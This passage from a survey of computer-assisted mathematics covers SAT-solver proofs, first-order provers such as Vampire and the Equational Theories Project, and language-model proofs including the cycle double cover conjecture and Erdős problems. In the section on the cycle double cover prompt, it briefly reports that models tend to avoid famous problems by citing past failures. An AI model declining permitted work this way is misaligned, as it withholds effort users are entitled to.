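| No splitting | about 1,000 hours (estimate) | – |
| 57 | 521 hours | 29 hours |
| 629 | 323 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 7,393 | 231 hours | 16 minutes |
| 89,384 | 338 hours | 2 minutes |
| 312,418 | 607 hours | 1 minute |

Very fine splitting takes more total computing time but lets more processors share the work. Heule found a similar curve on one piece of the five-colour problem, where about 10,000 cubes was best. With only a few cubes, the total time was longer than an ordinary solver's, apparently because some cases were about as hard as the whole problem. With too many, splitting took most of the time.

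A badly chosen split can make a problem take longer to solve than no split. On the 24-point problem, the look-ahead program that had worked for five colours would have needed about 10,000 hours, ten times the estimate without splitting. So Heule and Scheucher chose the splitting variables by hand, using those that describe three neighbouring points.

The list of cubes must also cover every possibility, and a solver can check this. The negation of a cube is a clause, so "x1 and x2 both true" becomes (not x1 or not x2). If the four negated cubes are unsatisfiable together, the cubes cover every assignment. If the cube with both variables false were missing, the other three clauses would have a solution, x1 false and x2 false, which is the missing case. For the five-colour problem, the list of negated cubes took up a gigabyte. Heule's check merged pairs of cubes that differed only in their last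 choice, and repeated this until nothing was left. For the hexagon, the corresponding check took 12 seconds.

### Pythagorean triples, Schur number five and the hexagon

Solving the million cases of the Pythagorean triples problem took about two days on 800 processors. The proof file was almost 200 terabytes, too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published a compressed 68-gigabyte list of cubes instead. Regenerating the proof from this list takes about 13,000 processor hours, and checking the proof takes another 16,000.

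At 7,824, only one of the million cases has a solution. With 2,520 fixed as red, 2,304 of the numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are red, while 625 and 7,800 are blue. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, since 5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. A person can follow that last step, but showing that those four numbers must have those colours requires the whole search.

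Heule's calculation for five colours showed that S(5), known as Schur number five, is 160. It used 10,330,615 cubes and 2,400 simultaneous runs of the solver, and finished in under three days. The proof file is over two petabytes, and preparing and checking it took 36 years of processor time, more than twice the time needed to find the proof. Unlike in the Pythagorean problem, no large set of numbers has the same colours in every valid colouring. There are 2,447,113,088 valid colourings of 1 to 160, counting those that differ only by a swap of colours as one.

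The hexagon search took 17,300 processor hours, including the checking. Its proof file would have filled 180 terabytes, but the solver passed each step straight to a checking program on another processor, so the file didn't need to be stored. The file sizes for the hexagon, Pythagorean and five-colour proofs are not all in the same format. In the same format, the hexagon proof would be about a third as large as the Pythagorean one, and the five-colour proof about ten times as large. Heule and Scheucher had not formally proved that the original formula expresses the geometric question. *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024) addresses this gap with the proof assistant Lean.

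To check their result on Keller's conjecture, Brakensiek and colleagues repeated the search on two larger graphs, which rely on earlier parts of the mathematical reduction, and again found no set of 128. The largest of these runs produced a 224-gigabyte proof. They also generated the formula for dimension eight, where the conjecture is false, and confirmed that Mackey's counterexample satisfies it.

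### The Erdős discrepancy problem

In the cases so far, the solver completed work that mathematicians had left unfinished. The discrepancy problem went differently. It concerns sequences of +1s and −1s. For any step d, one can add up the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, stopping at any point. The sequence's discrepancy is the largest absolute value these sums reach, over all steps and stopping points. Erdős conjectured in the 1930s that every infinite sequence has infinite discrepancy.

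For discrepancy 1, a person can do the search. Suppose the sequence starts with +1. The second term must be −1, or the first two would add up to 2. With d = 2, the second and fourth terms must also cancel, so the fourth is +1. The third must then be −1 for the first four terms to add up to 0. Continuing in this way fixes all twelve terms as + − − + − + + − − + + −. But the terms in positions 3, 6, 9 and 12 are −, +, − and −, which add up to −2. Starting with −1 fails in the same way, so the longest sequence of discrepancy 1 has eleven terms.

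For discrepancy 2, participants in Polymath, an online collaboration started by Timothy Gowers, had written a program that found sequences of 1,124 terms. They doubted that a clever search could settle the question. Konev and Lisitsa (2014), in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture*, settled it on desktop computers with a SAT solver, which found a sequence of 1,160 terms and showed that none has 1,161. The proof file was 13 gigabytes, comparable in size to the text of Wikipedia at the time.

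Donald Knuth then suggested a better way to encode sums. *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdős Discrepancy Properties* (2014) uses it in a revised formula with 11,847 variables and 41,970 clauses. The time to produce the proof fell from 21,500 to about 800 seconds, and the proof file shrank to 1.67 gigabytes.

SAT solvers could not settle discrepancy 3. A sequence of 13,000 terms took more than three days to find, and a run on 14,000 had given no answer after 17 days. Konev and Lisitsa got further by requiring the sequence to be completely multiplicative, meaning the term in position mn is the product of the terms in positions m and n. The longest such sequence with discrepancy 3 has 127,645 terms. Relaxing this rule near the end gave a sequence of 130,000 terms, but nobody knew how much longer an unrestricted sequence could be. Settling discrepancy 3 would still have left the problem open for every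 larger discrepancy.

Tao (2015), in *The Erdős discrepancy problem*, proved the conjecture for every discrepancy bound. He assumes that some sequence has bounded discrepancy and derives a contradiction. A step from the Polymath project uses Fourier analysis to replace the sequence with a random completely multiplicative function. Tao had recently proved a theorem about how the values of such functions at different numbers are related. It implies that the function must closely resemble a modified Dirichlet character, which is a type of repeating multiplicative pattern. A direct calculation then shows that the sums of such functions grow without limit.

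The discrepancy of a sequence of +1s and −1s can grow slowly. For example, let the nth term be +1 if the last non-zero digit of n in base 3 is 1, and −1 if it is 2. The sum of the first n terms then equals the number of 1s in n written in base 3. It first reaches 2 at n = 4, 3 at n = 13 and 4 at n = 40, so the sequence has to become about three times as long for each increase of one. A small change to the rule roughly halves the discrepancy, but Tao didn't know whether any sequence has a significantly lower one.

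Tao's theorem includes the case that Konev and Lisitsa had settled, but it does not give their exact value of 1,160. His argument could in principle give explicit bounds, but he expected them to be very weak, so that value still depends on the solver. Tao's paper mentions the solver results only among its numerical examples, and none of its three main steps uses them.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

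Several recent results come from solvers that found a mathematical object. The clearest example is the counterexample in *EFX Need Not Exist*, which answered a long-standing question in fair division. An unsatisfiable formula would have proved that a division without the kind of envy EFX rules out always exists for the number of people and goods tested. The solver unexpectedly found a satisfying assignment, and a second solver confirmed the result. The paper suggests that similar methods may solve other open problems.

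In 1999 Wendy Myrvold studied whether three of the special ten-by-ten grids from the section on encodings can exist such that overlaying any two gives every pair of symbols exactly once. Assuming that one grid contains a smaller four-by-four grid of the same type, Myrvold showed that the other two must take one of 28 forms, and ruled out 20. The remaining eight stayed open for more than 25 years. Barnoff and Bright report that Bright, Keita and Stevens then used the solver Kissat to find a pair of grids for each of the eight. In the hardest case, 24 of 49 runs had found nothing after a week, and the median time was about 6.7 days. Any proof that three such grids cannot exist must therefore use the third grid as well as the other two.

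According to a 1952 conjecture, five colours suffice only for the numbers up to 196 under the weaker rule, which ignores sums of two equal numbers. Fred Rowley's draft *Weak Schur number five exceeds two hundred* refuted this with a longer colouring. Vicenzi and colleagues cite the draft and give a colouring that reaches 207. Neither result determines the limit.

Some of the new results prove that objects with certain properties don't exist. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) uses cube-and-conquer to show that some patterns of wins and losses can't arise when five voters rank the candidates and the majority decides every pair. Its programs check each proof file, record a short fingerprint of it and delete it. *Certified computations on no-three-in-line problems* (2026) studies how many points of a cubic grid can be chosen with no three on a line. For a grid with five points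 along each side, a direct search would have needed roughly 88 days on one processor core, while a SAT solver took minutes.

| Problem | Answer | Variables / clauses | Cubes | Processor time | Proof file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős discrepancy 2 | longest sequence has 1,160 terms | 11,847 / 41,970 | none | about 800 seconds | 1.67 GB |
| Pythagorean triples | colourings up to 7,824 | 3,745 / 14,672 | 1,000,000 | 35,000 hours | almost 200 TB |
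| Schur number five | 160 | 805 / about 34,000 | 10,330,615 | 123,000 hours | over 2 PB |
| Keller, dimension seven | conjecture true | 39,424 / 200,320 | 21,557 | 43 hours | 224 GB for the largest graph |
| Empty hexagon | 30 points | 75,110 / 444,238 | 312,418 | 17,300 hours | 180 TB |
| Ten-by-ten grids, eight forms | pairs exist for all eight | – | – | median 161 hours on the hardest | not needed |
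| EFX fair division | counterexample with 3 people and 8 goods | – | – | about 20 hours | not needed |
| Weak Schur number five | at least 207 | 1,035 / 56,334 | none | 107 seconds | not needed |
| Five-voter tournaments | some patterns impossible | – | – | under 20 minutes for one formula | about 2 GB for that formula |
| No three in line, side five | exact maximum | – | – | minutes | checked |

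The size of a formula is a poor predictor of how long the search will take. The Pythagorean formula has the fewest clauses of the first five, but its search took about 800 times as long as Keller's.

### Where the search becomes too large

The sixth Schur number is harder to find than the size of its formula suggests. In 2017 the longest known colouring with six colours reached 536. A formula for 537 would have 3,222 variables and about 440,000 clauses, roughly as many clauses as the hexagon formula. With two colours, a number that can't be red must be blue, but with six, a number's colour is settled only after five others have been excluded, so the solver has to make far more choices before it reaches a contradiction. Heule thought that the value might be beyond any computational method, and suggested the fifth weak Schur number as a more realistic target.

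The Ramsey number R(5,5) is the smallest number of people that must include five who all know each other or five who are all strangers. Exoo showed in 1989 that 42 people are not enough, and Vigleik Angeltveit and Brendan McKay proved in 2024 that 46 are. Later work may have narrowed this range. The SAT formula for 43 people needs only 903 variables, one for each pair, and about 1.9 million clauses. Each clause covers the ten pairs among five people, so it forces a value only when nine of the ten already have the same value. In the Pythagorean formula, two numbers of the same colour are enough to fix a third. This made the Pythagorean problem feasible even though it has far more possible colourings.

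Symmetry makes the Ramsey problem harder, because renumbering the 43 people gives an equivalent graph that the solver may search again. *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) describes SAT Modulo Symmetries, a method in which an added program checks each partial graph during the search. If some renumbering of the partial graph comes earlier in a fixed order, the solver can abandon that partial graph. This removes repeated work, but the number of different graphs still grows as people are added.

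Horton's construction shows that no number of points guarantees an empty heptagon, so the hexagon was the last case for empty polygons. If the polygon may have points inside, larger cases remain. Erdős and George Szekeres conjectured that 33 is the smallest number of points that guarantees a convex heptagon, and in 2024 this was still unproved. The corresponding result for convex hexagons, 17 points, took 1,500 processor hours to prove in 2006. With the 2024 encoding, a solver proves it in 8.5 seconds, so better encodings can greatly extend the range of problems that solvers can settle.

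The three ten-by-ten grids were still out of reach in May 2026. Knuth rates that problem 50 for difficulty, the top of the scale.

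## Proving general statements with first-order provers

A finite formula can express the question of the sixth Schur number or of R(5,5), though the searches are too large. No finite SAT formula covers all groups at once. An encoding of groups with five elements uses 125 variables, one for each possible equation "i times j equals k", and clauses for the axioms. Groups with six elements need a new formula with 216 variables, and an infinite group would need infinitely many variables. A SAT solver can therefore test a statement about groups only one size at a time.

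In first-order logic, the equation xx = e, where e is the identity, is a single clause whether the group has two elements or infinitely many. A first-order prover combines clauses without listing the group's elements, and fills in variables only as far as each combination requires.

### Resolution and rewriting

Resolution, the rule SAT solvers use to learn clauses, also works in first-order provers, with substitution added. In clause form, the transitivity of "less than" is "not x < y, or not y < z, or x < z". Another clause might be a < b. Substituting a for x and b for y turns "not x < y" into "not a < b", which resolution cancels against the second clause. The result is "not b < z, or a < z", which holds for every z because the substitution leaves z as a variable.

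Equations need a second rule. If one side of an equation matches part of another clause after a substitution, the prover may replace that part with the other side. Superposition, the method behind Vampire, is a restricted form of this rewriting. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule, 2026) shows that problems consisting only of equations need just two rules. One is superposition, and the other derives a contradiction from a clause s ≠ t when a substitution makes s and t identical.

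The group example from the first section, that xx = e for all x implies xy = yx for all x and y, illustrates both rules. The negated conjecture is that some elements a and b have ab ≠ ba.

| Line | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (xy)z = x(yz) | group axiom |
| 2 | ex = x | group axiom |
| 3 | xe = x | group axiom |
| 4 | xx = e | assumption |
| 5 | ab ≠ ba | negated conjecture |
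| 6 | x(xz) = z | lines 1, 4 and 2 |
| 7 | x(y(xy)) = e | lines 1 and 4 |
| 8 | y(xy) = x | lines 6, 7 and 3 |
| 9 | yx = xy | lines 6 and 8 |
| 10 | contradiction | lines 5 and 9 |

Substituting x for y in line 1 gives (xx)z = x(xz). The left side equals ez by line 4 and z by line 2, which gives line 6. Substituting xy for x in line 4 and moving the brackets gives line 7. Substituting y(xy) for z in line 6 gives line 8, because the left side becomes x(x(y(xy))), which equals xe by line 7 and therefore x. Substituting y for x and xy for z in line 6 gives y(y(xy)) = xy, and line 8 shortens the left side to yx, which gives line 9. Line 9 turns ab ≠ ba into ba ≠ ba, which is impossible.

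### Saturation

Nothing marks lines 6 to 9 as useful in advance, so the prover keeps combining clauses and adding the results to its collection, a process called saturation. If no new consequences remain and it has found no contradiction, the conjecture doesn't follow from the axioms. Without line 1, for example, the other four clauses yield nothing new, so the prover can stop and report that xy = yx doesn't follow from the remaining axioms. In most failed runs, though, new clauses keep coming until time or memory runs out.

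Given unlimited time, superposition finds a contradiction whenever there is one, but in practice the prover has to delete clauses. It can safely delete those that follow from smaller ones, but recognising them is hard. Laura Kovács, a Vampire developer, described one test in an invited talk, whose abstract appears in the proceedings edited by Ignatiev and Szeider (2026), *29th International Conference on Theory and Applications of Satisfiability Testing (SAT 2026)*. A clause makes another redundant if some substitution turns all its literals into literals of the other. The same substitution must work for every literal, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. A single run often makes millions of these checks. Vampire can write each check as a small SAT formula, and any solution gives the substitution. Kovács reports that this speeds up the matching.

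Other limits remove the guarantee that the prover will find a proof if one exists. The older prover Prover9, for example, discards clauses above a set length, so its search may end without finding an existing proof. The best limits vary from problem to problem. Prover9 first took several hours to find a proof for one algebra problem, but needed only 0.2 seconds after users adjusted its options.

### What SMT solvers add

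A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, such as Z3 or cvc5, combines a SAT solver with separate programs for particular subjects, such as equality or arithmetic. Suppose a equals b or c, but f(a) differs from both f(b) and f(c). The SAT solver treats each equation as a true/false variable and might first set "a = b" to true. The equality program finds that f(a) would then equal f(b), and adds this implication as a clause. The SAT solver switches to "a = c", receives a similar clause and reports "unsatisfiable". For statements about all x, an SMT solver substitutes particular terms for x, and it may never try the ones a proof needs.

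In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a language model write an SMT solver for equality without quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"). It solved 7,468 benchmark problems, compared with 7,500 for Z3 and 7,494 for cvc5. The model needed close guidance, and its solver at first didn't handle "and" and "or". In one family of problems, x1 equals x2, x2 equals x3 and so on, each time by one of two routes, and the solver must determine whether the first and last can differ. They obviously can't, but the standard method goes through all 2ⁿ combinations of routes. Given a description of the difficulty, the model added a step that first works out what both routes have in common, and the solver then solved these problems instantly.

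### The Robbins conjecture

In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" and "not". Two of them are x + y = y + x and (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). The third, with n for "not", is n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x. Every Boolean algebra satisfies all three, but Robbins, Edward Huntington, Alfred Tarski and several students failed to settle whether everything that satisfies them is a Boolean algebra.

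Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory began using provers on the problem around 1980. Steve Winker found conditions that would be enough to solve it, among them the existence of two elements c and d with c + d = c. Every finite structure that satisfies the three equations has an element c with c + c = c, which meets this condition, so any counterexample had to be infinite and no search through finite tables could find one. In October 1996 William McCune's prover EQP derived the missing condition from the equations after about eight days of computing. EQP had the first two equations built into its matching, so it did not have to derive every reordering of every sum. People had reduced the problem to proving a short statement, and EQP found a proof that they had not found in sixty years.

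### The Equational Theories Project

Robbins's question was whether one set of equations implies another. In September 2024 Terence Tao started a project to settle 22,028,942 such questions about magmas. A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into one, with no further rules. There are 4,694 different laws, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, that use the operation at most four times, and the aim was to find out for each pair whether every magma that obeys the first law obeys the second. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants had answered all the questions by April 2025, with every answer checked in Lean.

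About 37 per cent of the implications are true. Most of the true ones follow from others by chaining two implications or by reversing the order of the operation, so only 10,657 needed a direct proof. Provers and simple rewriting programs found nearly all of these proofs within about nine days.

The other 63 per cent are false, and finite counterexamples refuted most of them. For example, on the set {0, 1}, let x ◇ y be 0 if x and y are both 1, and 1 otherwise. This operation is commutative but not associative, since (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 0 while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 1. The table of a single operation can refute thousands of implications. A search through all 4.3 billion tables with two to four elements took 165 processor hours, and 524 of the tables were enough to refute 13,632,566 implications, about 98 per cent of the false ones. With five elements there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables, too many to search exhaustively.

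Some false implications have only infinite counterexamples. For example, the law x = (x ◇ y) ◇ ((x ◇ y) ◇ y) does not imply the law x = (x ◇ (x ◇ y)) ◇ y, but every finite magma that obeys the first also obeys the second, so a search for a finite counterexample would never end. An infinite counterexample is the set of integers, with x ◇ y defined as the integer one step from x in the direction away from y, or x itself if the two are equal. This operation satisfies the first law but not the second, because for x = 0 and y = 1 the right side of the second law is 1.

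People invented families of constructions for such cases and used provers to test them. To check whether a counterexample could have a convenient extra property, they had a prover try to derive the second law from the first law and that property. If the prover failed within a long time limit, the property was probably safe to assume. Perhaps two dozen implications needed their own constructions. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

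The participants also asked which implications hold for finite magmas, and settled all of them except one and its mirror image. The open question was whether x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) implies x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x. In *FINITE*, the discussion thread that Tao (2024) opened, Jose Brox reported a Prover9 proof of the implication under an extra assumption. Tao and Matthew Bolan translated it into a few lines, which showed that, given the first law, the second holds exactly when every x has some y with y ◇ x = x. By February 2026 participants had constructed finite magmas of dozens of sizes that obey the first law, but none that breaks the second. Provers had also appeared to prove the full implication, but only because users had left quantifiers out of the input.

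Language models had little part in the project. They helped write visualisation tools, and ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law. Tao later said, as quoted by Brox (2025) in *Employing the newest AI tools*, that provers "were far cheaper to run" and already handled most of what the models could, and that the project was largely complete before the most advanced models appeared. A year later several people tried Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, on the open finite case without success. A small neural network trained on known answers predicted 99.7 per cent of the implications correctly, but it made about 66,000 errors and produced no proofs.

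Tao and Damek Davis built a competition on the same data. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (2026) explains its second stage, in which programs receive credit only for a Lean proof or a counterexample that the judge accepts. The entry *Rózsa* (2026) uses a language model only as an optional fallback.

Vampire proved that x = x ◇ (y ◇ ((z ◇ x) ◇ y)) implies x = x ◇ (y ◇ (z ◇ (x ◇ z))), but nobody could follow its 62-step proof, and Tao asked for a better one. Kondylidou and colleagues broke the proof into intermediate equations and had Vampire and Twee, another prover for equations, reprove each one. The best combination of the new proofs had 20 steps. Their tool shortened a proof of another implication from 151 steps to 10.

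### Which problems fit

CASC, the yearly competition for provers, gives each program a set of problems and a time limit. It ranks the programs by how many problems they solve with acceptable output, and also measures their average time, according to CASC's *The CADE ATP System Competition*. In 2025 Vampire and Twee were the two leading systems in the division for single equations. FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026), an announcement by a research group that helps develop Vampire, reports that Vampire won every theorem-proving category in July 2026. Winning shows that a prover is better than its rivals on those problems, but gives little indication of how many open questions it could answer.

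Provers do best with a few axioms and a short conjecture about elements of one structure, as in the magma project, where each problem had one equation as its axiom and another as its goal. Longer equations are much harder. Bolan and colleagues also looked for single laws that define division in groups, among 298 million laws that use the operation up to eight times. They proved that 179 work and that 21 more work for finite magmas, but runs of up to ten hours each failed to settle another 13. With Prover9, some of the successful proofs took 20 times as long as all 8 million true implications of the main project together.

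Most statements in research mathematics involve sets, functions, sizes and limits as well as the elements of one structure. Even "finite" is a problem, because no set of first-order axioms holds in exactly the finite magmas. The project's participants worked around this by choosing particular functions and adding the axiom that each is one-to-one if and only if it reaches every element, which is true of any function from a finite set to itself. About 200 of the extra implications for finite magmas came from this method, and others needed less obvious facts about functions.

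Set theory offers a general solution, since its axioms are first-order and nearly all of mathematics can be expressed in it. But each added axiom or definition gives a saturating prover more clauses to combine, most of them irrelevant to the goal. To prove the cycle double cover conjecture this way, a prover would have to derive the basic facts about finite graphs and linear algebra, or be given them as axioms, before it could use the older theorems on which the 2026 proof depends.

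## Proving general statements with language models

Unlike a first-order prover, a language model doesn't need a list of axioms. It learns from text that includes much of published mathematics, so a user can state a conjecture in a few sentences of English. But the proofs it writes may be wrong. Developers deal with this in two ways. They have copies of the model criticise each draft until they find no errors in a proof, or they have the model write its proofs in Lean and train it on the ones that Lean accepts.

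### Draft, criticise, retry

The user states the problem and what would count as a solution. The model works at length, trying an approach, testing it on small cases and often dropping it for another, and eventually writes a draft proof. Another copy of the model reads the draft, but not the working, and looks for gaps. The first copy then repairs the argument in response to the objections or abandons it. The cycle ends when a draft passes this check or the budget runs out. Many copies can work in parallel on different approaches.

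The critic is also a language model, so it may overlook an error for the same reason the writer made it. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, gave some idea of how often this happens. Its ten research-level problems came from mathematicians who had already solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten, sometimes with prompting from researchers. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably correct. OpenAI had initially been confident about one that the experts found to be wrong.

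### Learning from Lean

Lean can replace the critic if the model writes its proof in Lean's language. Suppose the model has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n ≥ 0. It proposes induction, and Lean splits the goal into two smaller ones. The first, the case n = 0, is a calculation. For the second, the model has to show that (n+1)² + (n+1) is even, assuming that n² + n is even. It proposes rewriting the expression as (n² + n) + 2(n + 1). Lean confirms that the two are equal, and the sum is even because both parts are. If the model had written 2n + 1 instead of 2(n + 1), Lean would have returned an error, and the model would have tried something else.

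Because Lean checks the proofs, developers can train a model on the results without paying anyone to mark them. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early system trained this way, which solved school competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The summary *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems* explains that every proof the system found became new training data, which helped it prove harder statements.

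AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, uses the same loop on a much larger scale. A language model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof trained on by trying to prove or disprove them. For a hard problem, it also generates many variants and trains on those before returning to the original. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, including the hardest, though people first translated them into Lean and AlphaProof took up to three days on some.

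Harmonic's Aristotle adds an informal stage. It drafts a proof in ordinary mathematical language, breaks the draft into lemmas, translates these into Lean and tries to prove each one. If it can't prove some of them, it revises the draft. Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus also works with Lean.

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from what the mathematician meant. Lean also needs a definition of every object in the statement, and somebody has to write any that its library lacks. A model that writes ordinary prose avoids both problems but loses Lean's guarantee that the proof is correct. Most of the recent results therefore combine the two methods, starting with an informal proof and following it with a Lean version.

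### The cycle double cover proof, from prompt to check

The cycle double cover conjecture, described in the first section, is a useful example of the informal method because OpenAI published both the prompt and the proof. The two-page *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"* defines the terms, states the conjecture and lists results that would not count, such as proofs for special classes of graphs or checks up to a fixed size. It names some general approaches but does not indicate which one might work.

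The rest of the prompt sets rules for the search. It allowed up to 64 copies of the model, called agents, to work at once under a coordinating agent. The coordinator had to start them on very different approaches and keep most of them unaware of the current favourite, so that they would not all settle on the same attractive but incomplete idea. If an approach ended at a missing lemma as hard as the conjecture itself, the coordinator had to mark it as blocked. Other agents had to challenge every draft and check for particular mistakes, such as treating a route that uses an edge twice as a cycle, or assuming an equivalent form of the conjecture. The agents could search the web for background but not for a solution.

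The prompt also instructed the model to assume that a complete proof existed, which nobody knew at the time, and to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that most of the prompt is there to get the model to put in the effort. Models tend to avoid famous problems by pointing out that people have failed to solve them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the model needed just under an hour.

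OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* is three pages long, including the references. It starts from the older results mentioned in the first section, which reduce the problem to graphs with three edges at every vertex and a three-bit label on each edge. Kilpatrick and Jaeger independently proved in the 1970s that suitable labels exist. The new step replaces the label on each edge with a pair of colours.

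Oum gives a simple form of the rule, in which an edge's colours are the labels of the other two edges at the same vertex. At a vertex with labels 001, 010 and 011, the edge labelled 001 gets the colours 010 and 011, and each of the three colours occurs twice. In the graph with four vertices and an edge between every pair, opposite edges can share a label, so both ends of each edge give the same pair of colours. The edges with any one colour then form a cycle through all four vertices, which gives the three cycles from the example in the first section.

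In other graphs, the two ends of an edge may give it different colours. Suppose an edge labelled 001 meets edges labelled 010 and 011 at one end, and 100 and 101 at the other. It gets the colours 010 and 011 from the first end, and 100 and 101 from the second. We can fix this by adding a fixed string, called a shift, to all the colours at a vertex, which doesn't change how often colours repeat there. Adding 110 at the second end turns 100 and 101 into 010 and 011, so both ends now give the edge the same colours. But the shift also changes the colours of the other two edges at that vertex, so the shifts have to be chosen so that the colours match at both ends of every edge.

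Finding the shifts means solving a system of linear equations in bits. A graph with n vertices has 3n/2 edges. Each vertex adds three unknown bits for its shift, and each edge adds one more because its two colours may match in either order. This gives 4.5n unknowns and, with three equations per edge, 4.5n equations. A solution can't be unique, since adding the same string to every shift gives another solution. Such a system, with as many equations as unknowns, has no solution for some right-hand sides, so the proof has to show that these never occur here.

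Geelen's presentation of the argument uses the fact that such a system has no solution only if some of its equations add up to 0 = 1. In any selection of equations whose left sides cancel, each vertex contributes 1 to the sum of the right sides if an odd number of its edges have equations in the selection, and 0 otherwise. Each of these edges has two ends, so an even number of vertices contribute 1 and the right sides cancel too. The system therefore has a solution, and the shifts exist.

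Geelen had written out the argument by 20 July, eleven days after the date on OpenAI's note. Oum's fuller version followed on 4 August. Each step is short enough for a specialist to check by hand. The newsletter writer Spencer reported that anyone could download and run a computer-checkable version.

Specialists agreed that the proof was short and that its parts were already known. Noga Alon of Princeton told Scientific American that its shortness was surprising, and the magazine judged that it needed few new ideas. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations, according to The Decoder. The problem is older than most news reports said. Zhang (2026), in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, uses a 1987 letter by the graph theorist Bill Tutte to date it back at least 80 years, and finds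 two early results in a 1949 paper by Tutte.

The proof gives slightly more than the conjecture asked for, because having eight possible colours means that at most eight sets of edges are needed, each with an even number of edges at every vertex. Oum points out that a bound Adrian Bondy conjectured in 1980 for graphs with three edges at each vertex also follows, because other mathematicians had already derived it from the existence of a cover. Bondy's more general bound doesn't follow from the method, and nobody has shown that five sets are always enough. *Graph Puzzles III.1* (2026) shows that five are enough for graphs with three edges at each vertex that contain a cycle touching every edge.

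### Erdős problems, from found papers to new proofs

Paul Erdős left a large number of open problems, many with cash prizes of $10 to thousands of dollars (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Bloom's website collects them and records which are open. This made them a convenient test for language models, but the records were incomplete. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Bloom explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and Weil deleted the announcement.

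In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle on Erdős problem 728, which asks how large a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! and both a and b are a substantial fraction of n. For example, 3! × 5! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440, and here a + b − n is 3 + 5 − 6 = 2. GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument that a + b − n can be about any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof.

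In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled a much better-known question, which Erdős asked in 1946. Given n points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? In a square grid, each point far from the edges has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve points at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these into unit distances. Larger grids and better-chosen distances raise the number of pairs above any fixed multiple of n, but only slightly. The number grows like n to a power that falls towards 1 as n increases, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

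The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n and a fixed δ above 0, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains. The conjecture is about the rate of growth, so a SAT solver could not have refuted it by finding a single set of points. The refutation needed an infinite family of sets and a proof that covered all of them. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and had not trained it specifically for mathematics, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told The Washington Post that the model had worked without human input. Alon called the result a "spectacular solution".

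### Ten results in August, 372 in October

At the start of August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of a model called Astra. OpenAI had chosen problems whose main question had gone at least a decade without progress. One result gives the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. Others settle two conjectures about how many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern.

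Another result concerns Erdős problem 183, which is related to the Schur numbers in the earlier sections. The problem asks for the smallest number of people such that, however each pair is given one of k colours, some three people have all three of their pairs in the same colour. A valid colouring of the numbers 1 to 160 in five colours gives a colouring for 161 people with no such three, if the people are numbered and each pair gets the colour of the difference between their numbers. So at least 162 people are needed for five colours. The August result covers every k and shows that the required number grows faster than any exponential function of k.

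Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems, at the prices of its public model, and notes that the company did not say how many other attempts failed. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed failures on other major problems and added that the company had not spent much on each one. The ten results came with 249 pages of mathematics and Lean proofs. A file in the release lists the twelve main statements, which noze recommends as the part for people to check.

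Progress then sped up. OpenAI began training another internal model on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether solutions to the equations of fluid flow always stay smooth, along with more than 100 other long-standing problems. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, this time with figures on how many problems it had attempted. The table shows the main figures from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), with percentages converted to approximate counts.

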